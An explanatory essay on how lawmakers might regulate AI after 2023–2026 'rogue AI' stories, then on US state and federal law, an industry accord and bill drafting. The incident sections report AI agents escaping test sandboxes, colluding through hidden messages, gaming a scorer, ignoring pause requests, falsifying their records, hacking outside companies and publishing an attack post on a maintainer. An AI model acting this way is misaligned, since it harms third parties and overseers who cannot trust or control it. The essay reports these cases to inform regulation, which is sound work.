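# Regulating AI after stories of rogue chatbots: what the rules would need to cover

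## What happened in the best-known rogue-AI stories

Journalists and politicians use "rogue AI" to describe an AI system that acts against what its maker, its operator or the public expected. The term has no technical definition. People have applied it to a program that an anonymous user told to destroy humanity, and to test systems that broke into other companies' computers without anyone telling them to. People calling for new rules tend to cite such stories together, as if they all had the same cause. Anyone drafting the rules has to consider them separately, because the person who could have prevented the trouble differs from story to story.

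### The basic terms

All of these systems run on a model, a program that a company has trained on vast quantities of text and other data to produce useful output from the input it receives. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies build the same model into many products. The organisation that trains the model is its developer, known in EU law as the provider of the model.

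Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let other programs send requests through an interface called an API. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can inspect it, refuse it or close the account that sent it. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

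A chatbot answers one message and waits for the next. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, to take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, written when such programs were new, the user supplies only a high-level goal and the model plans and carries out the steps.

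Two more parties, the deployer and the user, come between the developer and the outside world. The deployer builds the model into a product or starts an agent running, and the user gives the finished system its instructions. If a bank uses a model to run its help desk, the bank is the deployer and the customer typing a question is the user. When someone runs a home-made agent, that person is both deployer and user.

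Two older episodes still come up in the debate, both involving chatbots that could only write text. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch after users got it to post racist messages. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, sent messages to a New York Times journalist declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife.

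### ChaosGPT, April 2023

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up Auto-GPT, a free program that turns a language model into an agent, and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people and become immortal. The user also gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and showed the results on YouTube. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the system ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. It could browse the web, read and save files, exchange messages with other GPT agents and run code. A setting called continuous mode let it take each step without human approval.

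ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. It then printed its reasoning, which was that such a weapon requires power, power requires influence over people, and the influence should stay within the law. So it posted on Twitter about how destructive and selfish human beings are.

No harm to anyone has been documented, and the facts are hardly in dispute. The word "rogue" fits badly, since the program did what its user asked, as far as it could. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the program had neither the intelligence nor the means to do worse than tweet. The newsletter also made a more lasting point, that once somebody builds a system capable of severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it. The model's weakness prevented such harm in 2023, but the events of July 2026 suggest that people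 drafting rules should no longer count on that.

### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a minor code change from an account on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. The account belonged to an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software for setting up an agent on one's own machine. Shambaugh was applying a policy that requires human contributors, as the Casualty Actuarial Society noted in an article.

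The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. An apology followed on the same blog. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who recorded the events as they unfolded, wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was then still active on a range of other projects and that it was unclear whether its owner was paying attention.

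*The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, in The Decoder, reports that the operator then came forward anonymously and called the whole thing a social experiment. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* provides the fullest record and reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's instruction file. The agent had a harmless-sounding assignment, which was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. It ran on a virtual machine without access to the operator's personal data, and it had its own accounts, a website and the ability to set itself reminders. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

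The instruction file, which OpenClaw calls a "soul" document, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right, to call things out, and not to be an asshole. The file contained nothing like the elaborate tricks people usually use to get a model past its safety training, which Shambaugh found the most remarkable thing about it. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

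Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack post with no one instructing it or reviewing the text, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cited 59 hours of unbroken activity, research and thousand-word posts produced too quickly for a person, and prose quite unlike the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, nobody has activity logs beyond what GitHub shows, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during those 59 hours. One clause of the operator's denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the context plainly calls for "did not". Willison thought an unsupervised OpenClaw agent could plausibly behave this way, but also that an operator could trivially prompt an agent to do so while staying in full control.

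The 75% is Shambaugh's own careful estimate, so the case does not prove that an agent attacked a person unprompted. The established facts are that the post appeared, it named a real person, and the operator kept the agent running for six days afterwards. The attack harmed Shambaugh's reputation and took up his time, and the harm spread because media coverage then included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him.

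Shambaugh argued that the exact degree of autonomy changes little for everyone else, since such personal harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the person attacked, but a legislature has more reason to care about the difference. Defamation law already covers someone who orders a defamatory post, but it may not cover someone who merely left an agent running with brash instructions.

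### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

The next case began in a controlled test at OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and could fetch software packages only through an internal service.

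Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but those stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages, then got onto the internet, and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

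The best outside count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates in the same report that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

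Hugging Face was the first to make the matter public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. They finally gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data. The known damage is small for an attack on this scale, though California has since sued OpenAI over it.

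The timeline reflects worse on OpenAI than the damage does. The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public notice, and its investigators did not connect the alarm to the attack until 20 July. In late May, an internal team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent posting messages. When sustained agent activity knocked out the internal package service on 4 July, the leaders who handled the response did not know what those messages meant. They had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

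In its first statement, OpenAI attributed the attack to the models' fixation on finding solutions to the test, which they took from Hugging Face's production database. METR found that the agents' main motive was different. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving anything. But they had inferred from a published paper about the test that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and OpenAI itself said the whole campaign gained the agents nothing.

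Some of the agents noted the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", but the activity continued. The agents did divide their labour, and one handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But agents also blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Press summaries made the group sound grander than it was. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said that the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own". The "sacrifice" was an agent ending its own test run early to learn something about the scorer.

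METR's findings deserve more weight than any company's description of itself, but they have limits. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, which excluded both the activity in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without being marked. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents recorded in them had falsified parts of their own record, though as far as METR could see, only in small trials. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

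### Anthropic, Meta and a British government laboratory

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to review their own records. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it made public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). As before, the models were searching for a hidden flag and ran without the safeguards of the released products. This time they didn't have to break out to reach the internet. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet even though the instructions told the models they had no internet access.

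In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

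Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation within weeks. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, and conceded that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had re-run the models from points partway through the original records, with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism, looked more like luck, since the model kept attacking in most re-runs. Anthropic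 also reported more harm than it had in July. Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and the July report had not mentioned the deletion.

In its revised diagnosis, Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also built the models, but it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with wide access to staff and transcripts. Some of the July account still stands. Each run involved a single model working alone on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

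Much less is known about Meta's case. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a security test, after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The partner was again Irregular, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not identify the victim. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model altered the victim's internal systems, but relies on one unnamed person for that claim. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model had "gained unauthorized internet access". That wording suggests the model escaped, whereas Meta attributed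 the access to its partner's error, and a legislator who confuses the two will write a rule against the wrong failure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had its own incident in the same weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Faulty instructions had made some runs look unsolvable within the rules, but this cannot fully explain the behaviour, which also appeared in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve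 the task properly.

These cases became famous because someone looked into them and published the findings. The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026 that METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

### Five causes

Sorted by what went wrong, the stories fall under five causes, and the party best placed to prevent the harm changes with each.

Sometimes a user asks an AI to cause harm. ChaosGPT is the clearest example, and the blame lies with the person who typed its goals. Because that person was anonymous, the practical check is the developer, which can find out who its customers are, refuse a request or cut off an account. Rules and technical checks on who may use a model, for which functions and on what conditions, are called access control. They work only when requests pass through the developer's machines. If ChaosGPT had run on an open-weight model on its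 creator's own computer, no one could have refused the request.

Access control would have done little about MJ Rathbun. The operator asked for bug fixes, and switched between models from several companies so that no single developer could see everything the agent was doing. The harm came from the agent taking a loose instruction too far. Futurism reported a similar case at Meta, where an employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question and the agent posted its answer to a company forum without the employee's approval. A colleague acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they had no permission to see. In both cases the deployer could have prevented the harm by requiring a person to approve anything the agent was about to publish. Such a requirement is a usage restriction, meaning a limit on what a model or agent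 may do, whoever is using it. If Shambaugh's 20% possibility is true, however, the Rathbun case was a request for harm, and an approval step would have been useless because the operator would have approved.

An agent can also do damage on behalf of a stranger. Agents read web pages, messages and code written by other people, and an outsider can hide instructions there, hoping the agent will follow them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. AISI caught one of its test agents trying it on other automated systems, without any known success. When an agent is hijacked, neither the user nor the deployer wants the harm, and the developer of the underlying model may not see it. The people who can fix this weakness are those who write and maintain the agent software, and the deployers who decide how many passwords and accounts to give the agent. The safeguards are ordinary security engineering: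 narrow permissions, isolation and quick repair of known flaws. Concern about insecure agent software has also led some government bodies to restrict OpenClaw.

The break-ins of 2026 began differently, with systems pursuing their assigned task by forbidden means. No customer took part, and nobody outside the companies and their testers gave an order. Lawmakers often class this as loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend and may resist correction. Statutory definitions vary, and the term fits imperfectly here because the agents were pursuing the goal their testers had given them. The duty in these cases can fall only on developers and the firms and institutes that test for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every outside tester that runs its unreleased models with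 reduced safeguards. Testers must verify that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, monitor the run as it happens, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that may turn out to be false.

Anthropic believes better containment would have prevented its incidents, but that doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did without it. Part of the reason seems to be training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that could be passed by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems to score well. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause. OpenAI reached a similar view from its own records,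 which showed complex cheating becoming more frequent during one of the training runs behind its research model. Rules that cover only containment will miss this problem, and rules for users or deployers cannot address it because only developers can see it happening.

Last, a conversation can harm the person having it. The gravest examples are deaths linked to companion chatbots. This harm can occur without the chatbot using any tools or an outsider interfering, and the user may have asked only for company. Sandboxes and approval steps don't address it. Safeguards have to start with the business that offers the chat service, because it knows, or could find out, that a user is fourteen or is talking about suicide.

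## Deciding whether a new law is needed

Once a legislature has worked out who could have prevented an incident, it must decide whether to rely on existing laws, accept promises from the companies, or pass a new law. Each option had prominent advocates in Washington in the autumn of 2026, who were arguing mainly about frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of those models.

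### What the law already covers

President Trump says the government already has enough power. In September he wrote on social media of its "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Existing law does cover more than many calls for new rules assume. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could pursue AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. State tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when they are wronged, could also make the companies liable. But Ohm also said that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard meant for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*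 (2026). OpenAI did not intend its test agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody can prosecute the agents. California's lawsuit over the attack will be an early test of how far existing law applies.

The federal government also has a blunter power, export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, object that this power is opaque and want Congress to tie it to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. The episode weakens the claim that the government has no means of stopping a dangerous model, though the government does lack a public rule for when to do so.

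A few states have gone further and written laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do if it could, how they protect the model's weights from theft and how they use outside assessors. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, the restrictions on those uses and a summary of their risk assessment. They may redact trade secrets and security details. Smaller frontier developers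 only have to publish a shorter report with each release.

SB 53 covers some of the risks involved in the events of July. It requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the model that did most of the attacking at OpenAI was an internal one. But the law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The known damage in July was far below that. Each developer also writes its own framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for measures such as sealing a test environment.

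New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, it applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will have to publish safety frameworks and can already register with the state. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. California's and New York's laws do not apply to a deployer who builds on someone else's model, so the operator of MJ Rathbun would have no duties under either.

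### Whether the state laws will last

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to preempt state AI laws without a statute from Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the FTC has the authority to do this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its law in May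 with a version based on notices to consumers, while lawsuits over the original by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending.

Congress, unlike the president, clearly can override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on these subjects. The bill would leave alone generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing.

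In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. That version has better prospects now because Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), though Trump could veto it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has said she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

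For someone drafting a state law, duties on developers are riskier than rules for deployers, users and children, which would survive under the bill as introduced. Under a federal floor, state duties on developers would last only if they went beyond the federal minimum, and nobody has settled who would judge whether they do.

### The pledge of 29 September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent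 committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. It creates no legal duty, although its text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". The companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Even people close to the accord disagreed about its value. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

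Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, replied the next day at the hearing where Ohm testified. He said there was a growing understanding that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments, and he wanted a way to ensure that they were "not just empty declarations".

Past events give Kim's view some support. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that none specified who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined that September, and the promises included internal and external testing before release and protection against cyberattack, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). All six companies in the new accord except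 xAI had signed in 2023. Three of those five, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, later had the test incidents of 2026.

The accord is better than its predecessor in one respect, because it makes particular people responsible for checking, including a committee of the board. A public pledge can also have some legal force. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could treat a broken promise of an audit the same way. But the FTC would have to be willing to bring the case, and this approach wouldn't reach companies that never signed. Amazon, for example, is not among the six signatories, although Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch.

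### The case for mandatory rules

The main argument for mandatory rules is that companies have little financial incentive to restrain themselves. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether companies approaching the biggest stock-market listings in history would do so at their shareholders' expense. He was supporting a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would have the power to set enforceable standards and the right to see new models at least 45 days before release.

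News from the same week supports both sides of this argument. OpenAI had just halted a new model's rollout over safety concerns, though no law required it. But on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. Companies do restrain themselves voluntarily, but outsiders can't count on it and usually learn about failures late.

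Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, reaches a similar conclusion from product law. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents at the September hearing, which he chaired, and he argued that whoever makes a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. He wants mandatory testing before release on national-security grounds, and legislation to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, so support for binding rules does not follow party lines.

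Some in the industry want rules too. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Beier and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank that receives donations from Google, go further and would require a government licence for every frontier model, based on an independent audit.

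### The case for holding back

Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly argued from competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. The strongest version of their argument is that if leadership in cyberwarfare and weapons depends on AI, a rule that delays American developers by six months may hand the lead to a government that American safety laws don't bind, and the dangerous model would still get built.

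That is a serious objection to a moratorium, which House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected by saying that the United States would lose its edge. It is much weaker against duties to publish, because SB 53 has been in force all year and American companies have kept releasing stronger models. Rivals can also still cooperate in some ways. A week before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump later played it down.

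Sacks makes a different objection, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry benefits itself by bending the rules meant to restrain it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for auditors and lawyers and get through a 90-day wait, but a start-up can't. Established companies also have the staff to help write the standards, and may write them to suit the way they already work. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law, which should worry a drafter even if they did so for good reasons.

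How a law is drafted partly determines whether it favours large companies. California's $500 million threshold spares small companies most of the burden, while requiring a licence for every frontier model would burden newcomers as well. The worry about regulatory capture applies to self-regulation too, since the accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for their own conduct.

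Other opponents of immediate legislation object mostly to the timing. Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, argued in *Don’t fear agentic AI. Fear Congress doing nothing about it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Congress should first use its oversight powers to find out what present law covers, how courts and regulators are approaching agents, and what standards the industry is developing. That order is sensible, but Gooden also warned that if Congress does nothing, courts, regulators and a patchwork of state laws will settle the matter by default, so oversight must eventually lead to a decision.

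In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the emphasis on the developer. They expect AI to be transformative, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The summer's events partly support their view. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Better defences at the targets would have limited the harm whichever model was attacking, even an open-weight one that no American developer controls. But resilience is slow to build, and the victims pay for it while the developer saves money. A legislature could both fund defences and regulate developers.

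### What the public wants, and what other countries propose

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from a comparison of five surveys.

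Politicians can cite such figures as a reason to act, but the figures give little guidance on what to do. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, schoolwork or data centres, and none of these questions offered a choice between an audit and a liability rule. It is also uncertain how strongly people feel, since AI was rarely the main issue in the November elections, as Smith observes.

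The countries that might agree on common rules also hold very different positions. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.

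Such a compact could answer the objection about China better than any national law, because the same duties would apply to rivals. It could also become a reason to put off legislation for a year or two. In September, American officials pressed G20 members to take a hands-off approach, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Burnham needs Washington and Beijing to agree to something neither has asked for, and a national drafter would be unwise to wait for the result.

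### Do alarming stories produce bad law?

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, warned his colleagues not to legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". His warning reflects an old complaint that lawmakers who react to a frightening story write a rule for that story and get it wrong. One example is Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act, which Parliament rushed through in 1991 after widely reported dog attacks. The Act banned certain types of dog, but in 2018 a House of Commons committee concluded that the breed bans were failing to protect the public.

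The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Officials, campaigners and researchers work on proposals for years, waiting for a chance. When a problem attracts attention while politicians are able to act, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and advocates present the proposal they already have as a solution to that problem.

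Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the sudden events that can open such a window, which he called focusing events. They are rare, they cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's influence depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use it. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within about 17 months, having argued over oil-spill bills for more than a decade.

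The rogue-AI bills of 2026 fit this account. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The text of Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first said anything in public. An agent-security amendment by Representative Josh Gottheimer dates from 15 June, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft was public on 4 June. Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act came after the attack, on 3 September, but he was already working on agent security before it. The story seems to have sped up existing drafts, though it is impossible to say how fast they would have moved without it.

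Congress has also been slow to act so far. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut". Senate negotiators had been discussing a duty of care for developers, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Those bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September. That day, Cruz blocked Warner's bill, objecting that it gave the new board too much authority, Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the most alarming story yet had led only to hearings, drafts and a pledge.

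Kingdon's account points to a different danger, which is that advocates may attach a ready-made proposal to a recent event it doesn't fit. For example, many people associate the AI Kill Switch Act with the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might well not have covered it. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that occurs in structured testing, meaning deliberate trials of a model in a controlled setting, and the attack began in such a trial. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had escaped.

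### Questions to ask before drafting

A drafter can guard against both haste and poor fit by putting a proposal through a few questions while the story is still fresh.

Whether present law has a gap depends on the cause of the harm. If someone orders an attack post and defamation law already covers it, a new offence would add little. There is a gap when a developer's test agents break into a company that nobody meant to attack, because hacking law can depend on intent and SB 53 lets developers set their own containment standards. The drafter should also check whether the problem is a missing rule or a regulator that lacks the staff or will to enforce existing ones. A new statute will fix weak enforcement only if it also gives the regulator money and a duty to act.

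Lawmakers can check whether a rule would have changed the outcome of a real incident by finding the point in the record at which it would have made someone act differently. A duty to publish a safety framework would probably not have stopped the July attack by itself. A requirement to investigate forbidden internet access before resuming tests might have, since an OpenAI team had noticed such access in late May. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government write standards for organisations that deploy agents, and the standards would be voluntary for most of them. It is hard to find a point in July when those standards would have mattered, but they might have mattered a good deal at Meta, where an employee's in-house agent posted bad advice without approval.

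One test of a rule is whether it covers incidents that made no headlines. A law that applies only after a victim complains or a reporter asks questions will miss most of the dozens of lesser-known incidents that METR has documented. A law that defines its subject by the features of one famous case, such as many agents working together or an escape from a sandbox, will also miss most of them, and it will not cover Anthropic's incidents, which involved neither feature.

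## Choosing whom to bind when one model has many uses

A legislature writing new rules must then decide who has to obey them. For most products, that is mainly the manufacturer. Rules for a general-purpose model need to cover more than its developer, because the developer, the deployers who build on the model and its users each have only part of the knowledge and control needed to prevent harm.

### Why product law fits badly

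Product-safety law starts from a product's intended purpose. A manufacturer sells a circular saw for cutting wood. It can foresee common misuses, such as removing the guard, and must design the saw with them in mind. The manufacturer also knows how the saw works and controls its design, so it is fair to hold it responsible when the blade comes loose.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute this difference from task-specific AI to how each is trained. The developer of a program that scores loan applications starts with that task, trains the program on past loans and checks its predictions against loans whose outcome is known. The developer of a language model trains it to fill in missing words in huge quantities of text, and the resulting model can do many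 jobs that nobody trained it to do. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract and check computer code. A regulator might worry about unsuitable material in the story, leaked client secrets in the contract and security holes in the code, and no single standard covers all of these.

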